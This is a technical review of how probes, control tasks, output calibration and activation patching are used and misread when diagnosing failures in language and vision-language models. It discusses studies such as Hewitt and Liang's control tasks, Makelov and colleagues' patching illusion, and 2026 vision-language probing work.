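Much of the evidence for utilization failures comes from probes that find the right answer in a model's hidden states when the model gives a wrong one. Even if the probe scores are accurate, they may not show a utilization failure. The probe may have learned the task from its training labels or relied on the wording of the questions. If the signal is real, it may already be visible in the model's output probabilities without a probe.

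### Did the model know, or did the probe learn?

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on both the real task and a control task with random but consistent labels.

Suppose the real task is to label each word in a text as a noun or a verb. For the control task, the researcher flips a coin for every word in the vocabulary. "Coat" might get label A and "bicycle" label B, and each word keeps its label in every sentence. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

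$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of 5 points. Because it can memorize random labels so well, its 95% is weak evidence that the hidden states represent grammar. If it scored 94% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones, memorization would be a much weaker explanation for the 94%.

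Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, an early language model, with 45 grammatical labels.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest is far better at memorizing. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. It may have scored higher on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

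Other researchers have criticized control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they reward memorizing and don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74.5% on random labels, although other tests suggested the opposite. The random labels depend on word identity, which hidden states contain, so a high control score doesn't come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how compactly one could transmit the labels with the probe's help, which penalizes probes that need many examples or complicated weights.

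### Random labels in vision-language models

In *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) used random labels to test eight vision-language models. They applied VLM-Lens, their toolkit for saving hidden states from many open models, to CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. The questions asked about colour, material, number, shape or size, or had a yes/no answer. Each probe had a 512-unit hidden layer and received the average of all tokens' hidden states from either the middle or the last layer of the model.

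On Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-o, the probes were almost perfect for many types of question and clearly beat probes trained on shuffled labels. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the advantage was small, though mostly statistically significant. Sheta and colleagues interpret this small advantage as a sign of weaker competence. Results at the last layer were generally strong, except on BLIP-2 and PaliGemma.

Their control is much easier to beat than Hewitt and Liang's. Shuffling gives each example an unrelated label, so memorizing the training examples doesn't help on the test examples, and the control probe does no better than chance. Beating it shows that the hidden states are systematically related to the right answers, but not whether the model had already computed those answers or the probe, with its 512 hidden units, computed them from simpler information. Averaging over tokens may also have diluted the information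 about LLaVA's answers.

Random labels don't rule out surface cues either, because they also break the connection between the cue and the answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues also used CLEVR, and their probes identified the object's shape perfectly in all three models. But every question named the shape, as in "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?", so the probe didn't need any information from the picture. This objection doesn't apply to properties the questions didn't mention.

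*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, goes too far in treating high selectivity as proof that hidden states encode a property. A good control has to include the most likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for text-only models. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The probes' average AUC was higher than the second control's by 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

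### Probes that recognized the benchmark

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, show how convincing a shortcut can look. They asked whether hidden states distinguish questions that call for knowledge from those that call for reasoning. In their main experiment, they gave five models, with 7 to 31 billion parameters, text questions from eight knowledge subjects, such as anatomy, and eight reasoning subjects, such as formal logic. They tested each probe only on subjects excluded from its training data.

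The probes' macro-F1 was 0.78–0.81. Macro-F1 gives each of the two classes a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, then averages the two scores. Guessing gives about 0.5. But a classifier that received only fragments of the prompt's words scored 0.755. When the researchers gave the probes the same number of features as the text classifier, the advantage of hidden states over text was between 0.017 and 0.070. They recalculated this advantage for all 12,870 ways of dividing the 16 subjects in half. Depending on the model, 18–44% of the divisions gave an advantage at least as large as the observed one, so it could easily be chance.

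They also split the subjects by alphabetical order, which has nothing to do with how a model processes questions. A probe on OLMo 3 7B scored 0.802 when its training and test questions came from the same subjects, but only 0.574 on new subjects, because it had mostly learned which subjects belonged to which half.

A smaller experiment with images compared five benchmarks the researchers classed as knowledge-oriented, including MMMU and AI2D, with five that test capabilities such as reading documents. All five capability benchmarks use images but only three of the knowledge benchmarks do, so a probe could raise its score a lot by detecting whether there was an image. The next table shows macro-F1 before and after the researchers removed whatever they could predict linearly from two sets of cues.

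| Model | Unadjusted | Without length, format and image presence | Without wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.879 | 0.210 | 0.591 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.858 | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.899 | 0.538 | 0.735 |

Classifiers that used only the text scored about 0.80, so the unadjusted results are poor evidence of a general difference between knowledge and reasoning. The adjusted results are also hard to interpret. A score of 0.210 is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the adjustment removed the cues but also distorted the remaining information. The adjustment may also have removed real differences that coincide with long prompts or with images.

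The study could easily have missed a real signal. In the text experiment, the researchers planted an artificial difference between two groups. Their adjusted probe detected it in none of ten trials when the difference was two standard deviations, and in five of ten when it was four. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad therefore say they can't exclude moderate effects.

### A model that always answers yes

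Even a probe that passes such tests may not reveal anything hidden. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever someone asks whether a photograph contains a bicycle, because its yes/no margin (the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no") is always positive.

| Photograph | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle in plain view | 5.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Bicycle behind a fence | 4.2 | Yes | Yes |
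| Motorcycle | 3.0 | Yes | No |
| Empty street | 2.4 | Yes | No |

The model is right half the time, no better than guessing without the photographs. But both photographs with a bicycle have higher margins than both without one, so the margin's AUC is 1. Raising the threshold to 3.5, a simple form of calibration, makes every answer correct. A probe could find the same information in the hidden states, but here the output probabilities are enough.

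Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a real case of this, though they studied only language models, without images. Each prompt gave premises and a conclusion, and the model had to say whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200.

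The margin is closely related to a linear probe. If $h$ is the final hidden state after the usual rescaling, and $w_{\text{yes}}$ and $w_{\text{no}}$ are the rows of the model's output matrix for the two words, then

$$m = (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}})\cdot h.$$

Calibration keeps the model's output weights and changes only the threshold. A probe learns new weights and can also use an earlier layer. Comparing their results helps show whether errors come from a poorly placed threshold or from an output step that doesn't use information the model contains.

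| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The smallest model's probe classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly, about 40 points more than the model's answers. A better threshold recovered 31 of those points. Putting four worked examples in the prompt helped about as much, raising accuracy to 81.4%, mainly by shifting the margins down until about half were below zero. The largest model had a different problem, writing neither "yes" nor "no" in 113 of its replies, which Villuri and colleagues avoided by using its logits directly.

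The probe's advantage in AUC shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the outputs. The evidence is good for this task, but scores so close to 1 leave little room for a difference. In the largest model, the margin's AUC of 0.980 means that it ranks 2.0% of pairs wrongly, compared with 1.1% for the probe, so the probe still avoids almost half of the errors. But the uncertainty is large, and the true advantage could be close to zero.

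A harder task gave the probe more of an advantage. When the 0.6-billion-parameter model had to check where an ant ended up after two or three moves on a grid, the probe's AUC was 0.704 and the margin's was 0.587. With four to six moves, both were close to chance (0.581 and 0.538), so the probe had little to detect. A fitted threshold also can't correct a reversed ranking. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of "yes" and "no", one arrangement of the options gave the margin an AUC of 0.03, meaning the model's scores put almost every pair in the wrong order.

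Surface cues also contributed to the probe's success on the logic task. Removing the premises, which the model needs to judge a conclusion, lowered the probe's AUC only from 0.962 to 0.817, so the altered conclusions were evidently often implausible on their own. But when the change only swapped the roles of two things and kept the same words, removing the premises lowered the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592. The probe must have relied mostly on the logical connection in those cases.

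In another test, models wrote their own conclusions, and ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted errors at least as well as the hidden states did. Wrong conclusions were often fragments, which a reader could see without a probe.

### What carries over to images?

The same problem could explain some failures attributed to unused visual information. On BlindTest's overlapping circles, for example, part of the gap between the probes and the written answers may come from a bias toward "yes" or toward "no".

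A higher threshold for the yes/no margin might have corrected some of the wrong "yes" answers on the photographs where Lan and colleagues replaced an object, while also making the models answer "no" about objects that were present. Fitting the threshold on one set of photographs and testing it on another would show how much the models improve.

The results in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) seem to favour probes strongly. The study compared two ways of predicting whether three models had correctly answered POPE's questions about objects in photographs. Linear probes on hidden states had an AUC of 0.956 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.738 for PaliGemma and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL. Output confidence (the probability of the model's chosen answer) had an AUC of only 0.53–0.55.

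That is a weak test of what the outputs contain, because confidence doesn't indicate which answer the model chose. If a model's errors are mostly false "yes" answers, a predictor should use both the answer and its probability. The study's results also suggest that output confidence missed something. When each model answered ten times, the agreement among its answers predicted errors with an AUC of 0.78–0.81. For a yes/no question, agreement is only a rough estimate of the answer's probability, so it shouldn't predict errors much better than the probability itself.

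The test sets were also small. A fifth of the 1,000 POPE questions would include only about 25 that Qwen2-VL got wrong. Across four benchmarks, the probes beat output confidence in 7 of 12 comparisons. For PaliGemma, output confidence beat the probes on VQAv2 (0.892 against 0.795) and on questions about text in photographs (0.859 against 0.806). Mann and colleagues describe the probes as strong but not universally better.

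There is better evidence that information can disappear before it reaches the outputs. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses pictures that contradict a familiar number, as a drawing of a five-legged dog would. Probes at each layer of two Qwen models estimated the count from the last token of the prompt. When the model gave the familiar number instead of the correct one, a probe at some middle layer gave the correct count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. In later layers, the probes' estimates shifted increasingly towards the familiar number.

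A new threshold can't recover a count that is gone by the last layer, but it could help if the correct count is still a close second in the output scores, so those scores need checking too. Searching many layers also makes it more likely that one will favour the correct count by chance, though the study accepted only layers whose probes were over 90% accurate on new examples.

How much information the outputs contain also depends on what counts as an output. An ordinary user sees only the written answer, while a developer may have the probability of every word. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B about objects in photographs, then tried to predict whether each photograph contained a person, which the questions hadn't mentioned. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

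| What the probe received | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden states at the best layer | 94% |
| Several hundred of the highest logits | 92% |
| Only the 20 highest logits | 58% |
| The logits for "yes" and "no" | 50% |

The outputs can reveal almost everything the hidden states reveal about the person, or nothing, depending on which outputs are counted. The logits for hundreds of apparently irrelevant words carry this information, but extracting it still requires a trained probe.

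A user without access to probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly, but this takes many attempts when the model is strongly biased. At a margin of 5, the model answers "no" only about 0.7% of the time, or once in 150 attempts. The information is hidden from that user in practice, even if a developer could recover it with one threshold.

### Better probe scores, worse models

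Developers might hope to use probes to choose an image encoder, since probing an encoder takes much less compute than training a complete model. In *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026) tested how well this works. They connected different encoders to the same language model and trained each combination on the same 665,000 examples, keeping the encoder frozen. They also trained linear probes on the encoders to classify images in a range of datasets.

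The table compares these probing scores with the complete models' average performance on answering questions about images and locating objects in them.

| Encoder | Probing score | Complete model |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| MaxViT-B | 78.1 | 51.4 |
| VMamba-S | 79.5 | 59.3 |
| ViTDet-B | 52.8 | 60.4 |
| ViTDet-L | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| ViTDet-L with a larger bridge | 56.2 | 61.0 |

MaxViT-B's probing score is twice that of ViT-S, but the complete model built on it performs slightly worse. Across the 15 encoders with the same training images and picture size (the ViT, MaxViT, MambaVision and VMamba families), the published probing and complete-model scores correlate at about 0.54. Without the three VMamba encoders, which did well on both measures, the correlation falls to about 0.10.

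Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla suggest that training an encoder to classify images causes it to discard spatial detail. Their probes could easily fail to detect this, because each one took a single vector for the whole image and predicted only its category. A probe for object positions might predict the complete model's performance better.

But the two ViTDet-L results come from models with the same encoder, so any given encoder probe would score the same on both. Adding one layer to the bridge still raised the complete model's score by more than nine points. Developers can use a probe to check whether an encoder supplies certain information, but the rest of the model determines how much of that information becomes useful.

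### Controls for a probing study

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a model knew which hook held Nora's green coat but answered wrongly. A convincing study would include the following controls:

1. Test the probe on new hallways and new wordings of the question. Randomly dividing similar examples between training and testing lets the probe succeed by recognizing them.
2. Train one classifier on the words of the question and another on hidden states from runs without the photograph. The probe should clearly beat both. This would also catch clues like those that gave away many unanswerable questions.
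3. Give control probes random labels that follow the likeliest shortcut. If the same hallways recur, each hallway should have one random label.
4. Choose the layer, token and size of the probe on separate data, before the final test.
5. Compare the probe with the model's logits for "left", "middle" and "right", after fitting an adjustment to each word's score on other examples. This removes a general preference for one hook.
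6. Report the probe's accuracy separately for questions the model got wrong, along with the number of such questions.
7. If the probe finds nothing, plant a weak artificial signal in the hidden states and check whether the probe can detect it.

A probe that passes these tests would be good evidence that the model had information about the coat's position that its answer scores didn't reflect. To show that the model could have used this information, researchers would need to change the hidden states and observe the answer.

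## Can changing internal states show what caused a failure?

Researchers have patched, edited and retrained parts of vision-language models that fail to combine facts, count objects or compare images, in order to test whether the information a probe finds affects the answer. These changes often alter the answer, but it is harder to tell what they reveal about the original error, because a patch can succeed for reasons largely unrelated to that error.

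### Cards that models read correctly but can't combine

Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, showed models a grid of cards. Each card gave an item's cost, weight, value, colour, type and list of compatible items. The model had to choose three items that stayed within a cost budget and a weight budget, included a required colour, did not contain too many items of one type, and were all compatible with each other. Only one choice was valid. The study used 400 grids each of two, four, six and eight cards. (With two cards, the model simply had to choose both.)

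When the models saw one card at a time, seven of the eight read every field on all 8,000 cards correctly, and InternVL3-8B misread one card. They were much less accurate when choosing from eight cards.

| Model | Valid choices, cards as a picture | Valid choices, cards as text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 4.75% | 15.25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.75% | 15.50% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10.25% | 16.50% |
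| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.25% | 19.25% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.50% | 9.75% |
| InternVL3-8B | 14.00% | 32.50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 18.50% | 28.25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 19.75% | 33.50% |

Eight cards allow 56 possible choices of three, so random choice would be right 1.8% of the time.

Reading one card is easier than finding it in a crowded picture, so Dai and colleagues also asked four of the models about each card while showing the whole grid. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read every field of every card correctly in 362 of the 400 eight-card grids, but made a valid choice in only 21 of those. InternVL3-8B made a valid choice in 52 of the 389 grids it read perfectly. LLaVA-OneVision read only eight grids perfectly, too few to judge its choices.

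Another control described the cards indirectly, for example by their costs, and asked for their labels. The model had to find three cards but not work out which ones go together. With eight cards, four models were right 65.75–97.50% of the time, compared with 5.75–12.50% on the original task. So they could usually find cards, and the text results show that removing the picture didn't solve the problem either.

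The researchers also tested each kind of constraint separately. More choices are valid when only one kind applies, so the table includes the expected score from choosing at random, calculated from the average number of valid choices.

| Constraints with eight cards | Four models, cards as a picture | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and type | 90–96% | 65% |
| Cost and weight | 37–56% | 27% |
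| Compatibility | 12–48% | 6% |
| All of them | 6–14% | 1.8% |

The models were only moderately better than chance at adding up costs and weights, even when nothing else affected the answer. What Dai and colleagues call an integration gap therefore includes ordinary difficulty with arithmetic and search. They found a similar gap when models had to find the cheapest route through a network from cards that each described one link. With 16 links, the four models found it 13–43% of the time, although they had read every link correctly in isolation. The route always consisted of the three cheapest links, so the models could have found it by picking those.

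These tests asked for the answer alone, so the models had no room to write down sums or try out combinations. In the study's own test of longer reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct made a valid choice in 11 of 195 eight-card grids when it had to answer immediately, and in 94 when it first reasoned through every card and constraint. Dai and colleagues conclude that a sizeable gap remains, since 101 answers were still invalid. But only 104 of the 195 replies contained an answer in a readable format. If only those replies could count as valid, the model was right in 94 of 104, or 90%. The other 91 of the 101 failures would then be replies without a readable answer, though in some of these the reasoning may never have reached one.

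### Solution membership and correctness

Dai and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state of the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. Membership probes predicted whether a given card belonged to the valid choice, and correctness probes predicted whether the model's answer would be valid. With eight cards shown as a picture, the membership probes had an average AUC of 0.69–0.73 across four models, and the correctness probes had 0.52–0.61.

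The two figures aren't directly comparable. Each card belonged to the valid choice in 34–42% of the grids, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered only 23 of the 400 correctly, so its correctness probe had few correct answers to train on. A membership probe can also do fairly well by detecting that a card is cheap or has many compatible partners, even if the model hasn't found a valid set. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that separate guesses about each card may not form a valid set.

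The results for individual cards suggest another explanation. In all four models, the probe read membership best for card A, with an AUC of 0.81–0.92. A model that lists its choices in alphabetical order must first determine whether to include card A. The last token may therefore hold mainly the information the model needs to start its answer. Comparing the probe's predictions with the model's probability of naming A first would show whether the probe reveals anything beyond the output.

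### Patching the failed choices

For the interventions, Dai and colleagues needed failures with a known correct counterpart. They took a clean grid and turned one card outside the valid choice into a decoy. The decoy was cheap, light and the required colour, but incompatible with the other items, so the valid choice stayed the same. They kept the pairs in which the model answered the clean grid correctly and the decoy grid wrongly.

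They then ran the model on the decoy grid and replaced the hidden states of all prompt tokens at the output of one block (layer). The new states came from either a matched donor (the clean version of the same grid) or a mismatched donor (a different clean grid with a different solution). If any disturbance could fix the answer, both donors would help. The table gives the share of valid answers after patching for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 blocks, on 99 four-card grids.

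| Patched block | Matched donor | Mismatched donor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.96% | 0% |
| 24 | 87.88% | 0% |
| 27 | 3.03% | 2.02% |

Recovery at block 0 is nearly inevitable. Once every prompt token has its clean state, the remaining 35 blocks do almost what they would have done with the clean picture, which the model answers correctly. This recovery doesn't show where the error arose, because it would look much the same whether the model misjudged the decoy in block 5 or block 20.

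The collapse between blocks 24 and 27 is more informative, but it doesn't locate the error either. The answer is structured text, so the model writes several fixed tokens before it names a card. The patch does not replace the hidden states of these answer tokens, which attend to the prompt at every block. When the researchers patch the output of block 27, the answer tokens have already attended to the decoy grid in 28 blocks and can attend to the clean states only in the last eight. The collapse probably marks the depth by which these tokens have received the prompt information needed for the answer. Dai and colleagues likewise describe the recovery range as a property of the intervention, not as the place where an error begins.

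The contrast between donors is also weaker evidence than it looks. A patch from a mismatched donor carries over that donor's solution, and if the model gives that solution, the answer is wrong for the grid being tested. A donor with different cards but the same correct letters would be a better control. If patching from that donor also restored the correct answer, the patch would be transferring an already chosen answer rather than information about the cards.

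With four cards, the model leaves out exactly one, and the decoy is the only card outside the solution, so recovery means only that the model stopped choosing the decoy. With eight cards, the model can avoid the decoy and still give an invalid answer. After patching at block 24, it avoided the decoy in 92% of cases with matched donors and 63% with mismatched donors. Valid answers were 67 percentage points more common with matched donors.

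The patched grids are also an unusual sample. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 441 of 1,000 clean four-card grids correctly, and random choice would get 250. If the model guessed whenever it couldn't work out the answer, about 42% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. The decoy changed 145 correct answers to wrong ones, but it also changed 78 wrong answers to correct ones, as one would expect if many answers were unstable guesses. A patch from the clean run restores a lucky guess as readily as an answer the model worked out. With eight cards, the researchers screened 4,800 pairs to find 118 usable ones, so the patching results come from a small minority of the model's answers.

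Patching only some of the tokens shows how information moves through the model. At block 0, replacing only the image tokens with those from matched donors restored the answer, while replacing only the text tokens didn't help. By block 24, replacing either set gave matched donors an advantage of about 37 points, and replacing both gave 88. Some of the information had evidently passed from the image tokens to the text tokens by then, as in the blocking experiments on LLaVA models.

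Matched donors stopped helping about 60% of the way through Gemma-3-4B but still helped 85% of the way through InternVL3-8B. These comparisons use 34 and 60 pairs with four cards, and only 6 and 11 with eight.

### When an edited picture barely moves the answer

A patch can also transfer states from a failed run, which answers a different question. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* used 197 pairs of pictures, each with a normal picture and one edited to change a familiar count, such as an ostrich given a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. Probes showed that in many of these failures, a middle layer favoured the correct count before later layers favoured the familiar one.

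To find out which hidden states affect the answer, the study ran the model on the normal picture and replaced the last prompt token's hidden state with the one from the edited picture. It then measured how far the output moved towards the edited count, using the edited count's logit minus the familiar count's logit.

| Where the state was replaced | Average shift in the margin |
|---|---|
| Before layer 27 | 0.067 |
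| After layer 27's attention step | 0.227 |
| After the whole of layer 27 | 0.223 |
| After the last layer | 0.301 |

The last token's final state determines the output, so replacing it must reproduce the full effect of editing the picture. That effect is only 0.301, an increase of about 35% in the odds of the edited count relative to the familiar one. Replacing the token's state before layer 27 reproduces less than a quarter of the effect, while replacing it after that layer's attention step reproduces about three quarters.

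The effect of patching grows towards the last layers partly because of the method. After an early patch, the image tokens still come from the normal picture, and the last token can take information from them again in every later layer. This weakens the usual reading that the late states, and not the earlier ones, control the answer. The jump at layer 27 suggests that the last token takes in something important from other tokens there, but it doesn't show that the model was going to use the count readable in the middle layers in its answer.

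The experiment also can't explain why the model didn't answer with the correct count. The model usually got the edited picture wrong, so the patch copies states from runs that mostly failed. It traces the edit's small influence but doesn't show why that influence was so small. A more direct test would take the runs in which a middle layer favoured the correct count and block the later layers' updates to the last token one at a time. If blocking one update made the model answer correctly, that update would be a plausible cause of the error.

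The study found a matching correlation in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. In all three models, the edit's effect on the probes predicted its effect on the output weakly in the middle layers and strongly in the late ones. The study replaced states only in the 3-billion-parameter model.

In a separate test, the study blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps and counted the answers that never changed. On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, about half of the answers stayed the same even when no outlines were visible. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but the unchanged answers were 93.3% correct. The study interprets this to mean that the benchmark gives credit for answers that ignore visual detail. However, an unchanged answer is the same one the model gave for the clear photograph, so the accuracy of these answers should be close to the original 92.7%. A model that examined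 every clear photograph carefully and said "no" whenever it could see nothing would produce similar numbers.

### Patches that open an unused pathway

All these patches replaced whole hidden states. Researchers often want to be more precise and replace only the part of a state that lies along one direction, which they hope represents a single property. If $h$ is the current state, $h'$ the donor's state and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched state is

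$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change a model's behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Its simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$. The network stores three values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries $x$ to the output.

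Suppose the input is 1 and the donor's input is 5, so the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction that combines the first two values equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2\times 2+1=5$. This is the same output as if the patch had replaced the stored number, but the third value is still 1. The output changed because the first value differs between the inputs and the second, normally dormant, affects the output.

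Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John visit a store, John hands over some milk, and the model has to name the recipient. The researchers searched for directions that would make the model treat the two names as if their order were reversed, and so favour "John" over the correct "Mary". They found one in the small network within layer 8 and another in the hidden state after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

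| What they patched | Reduction | Using only the part that can affect the output |
|---|---|---|
| All of layer 8's small network | −8% | |
| One direction in that network | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| The whole hidden state after layer 8 | 123.6% | |
| One direction in that hidden state | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The small network computes 3,072 internal values but outputs only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal state cannot affect the output. Removing the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of the effect, though it should have made no difference if the direction carried the relevant information. Replacing the entire internal state also didn't help, which is another warning sign. The direction in the hidden state passed both checks.

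Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They regard such effects as facts about how networks spread information over many values. They also consider the patch in GPT-2 Small a failure to find anything, because it changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that shifts the preference by half is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

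The reply's main technical argument is that the test for inert parts also rejects the third value in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the number. With inputs 1 and 5, patching along the part of that direction that can affect the output gives 1.8 instead of 5. But this result depends on not rescaling the shortened direction to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make matters worse, although with rescaling the formula gives exactly 5. It also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because only one direction can affect the output of a single-output network. The copying network therefore can't show whether the test separates faithful directions from misleading ones. That evidence has to come from larger models, where comparing the patch with replacing the whole state is a useful second check.

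Dai and colleagues' full-prompt patches avoid this problem because they replace complete states. The risk is greater for steering methods that add one direction to a hidden state, such as those that push models towards one modality or towards abstaining. Adding such a direction can reliably change behaviour even if the model doesn't use that direction on ordinary inputs.

Makelov and colleagues connect this to editing facts in language models. They prove that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple change in a layer's weights. That would explain an earlier finding that researchers can rewrite a fact by editing layers where it doesn't seem to be stored. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the repaired part caused the failure.

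### Two ways to fail at comparing images

In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) combined probes, interventions and a repair. Each question shows two images, and a marked point or shape in the first corresponds to one of four options in the second. The correct option is an exact copy of a squiggle, the same point in another photograph of the scene (from HPatches), or the matching part of a different object of the same kind (from SPair-71k).

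Zhang compared the model's calibrated outputs with a probe on the token where the model gives its answer, so that a preference for one answer letter would not look like hidden knowledge. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Task | Model's answers | Probe | Probe's lead over calibrated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 41% | 64% | 21.3 points |
| Same scene | 77.0% | 80.4% | 2.6 points |
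| Object parts | 43.8% | 43.3% | −2.7 points |

On squiggles, a probe of the answer token finds information about the match that calibration doesn't recover. The probe's lead was almost as large (19.0 points) for shapes with familiar names, so a lack of words for the squiggles doesn't explain it. On object parts, the answer token holds no more information about the match than the answers do. A method that compared the image tokens at the marked points found the right match 16.3 points more often than the probe did. That method was given the locations of the points, but the image tokens evidently contained useful information that never reached the answer token.

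Zhang then tested whether the model used the information the probe decoded. Removing the probe's directions from the answer token, or making them two or four times stronger, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. This is good evidence that those directions at that layer don't drive the answer. It is weaker evidence about why the model fails, because the same edits also had no effect on photographs of the same scene, where Qwen3-VL-8B is usually right. The layer was also hard to influence on squiggles, since even a strong push towards another letter changed only 2.8–3.8% of the answers.

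Zhang next looked for the step that compares the images, and identified 32 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B that attend from tokens in the second image to the matching place in the first. Spreading these heads' attention evenly over the first image, without changing its total, lowered accuracy by 17–32 points on squiggles and photographs of the same scene. The same change to other heads lowered accuracy by at most 6.8 points. On object parts, changing the identified heads lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points, so the original models barely used them for that task.

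Keeping the total attention constant was important. When Zhang completely blocked the heads' attention to the first image, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on squiggles fell by 17.4 points. But in almost half of the cases, the size of the model's hidden states left the normal range. In the cases where it stayed normal, accuracy fell by only 3.1 points. Much of the overall drop may have come from pushing the model into states it never normally enters.

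### Repairs and what they transfer to

If the heads compare the images badly, as Zhang's diagnosis for object parts holds, training them to compare better should help. Zhang trained small added weights for these heads alone, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, on 2,000 questions from SPair-71k. For comparison, Zhang used the same procedure on random heads in the same layers and, in another run, trained a similar number of weights spread over all layers. None of the training used the other tasks in the table, two of which come from the BLINK benchmark.

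| Trained weights | SPair-71k | HPatches | BLINK, object parts | BLINK, same scene | Squiggles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B: none | 43.0% | 78.2% | 36.7% | 66.9% | 41.4% |
| Comparison heads | 71.2% | 93.4% | 54.9% | 80.2% | 55.1% |
| Random heads | 67.7% | 89.9% | 49.9% | 80.8% | 45.1% |
| All layers | 79.2% | 95.3% | 65.5% | 89.9% | 40.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B: none | 35.4% | 53.1% | 30.9% | 43.6% | 52.6% |
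| Comparison heads | 60.5% | 83.7% | 36.7% | 56.2% | 36.6% |
| Random heads | 58.4% | 82.9% | 36.9% | 62.2% | 47.4% |
| All layers | 72.8% | 94.1% | 61.4% | 84.5% | 49.2% |

The repair also helped on other photographs, though InternVL's gain on BLINK's object parts could be due to chance. But the InternVL model that improved most on photographs through its comparison heads lost 16 points on squiggles, where the original model had relied on the same heads.

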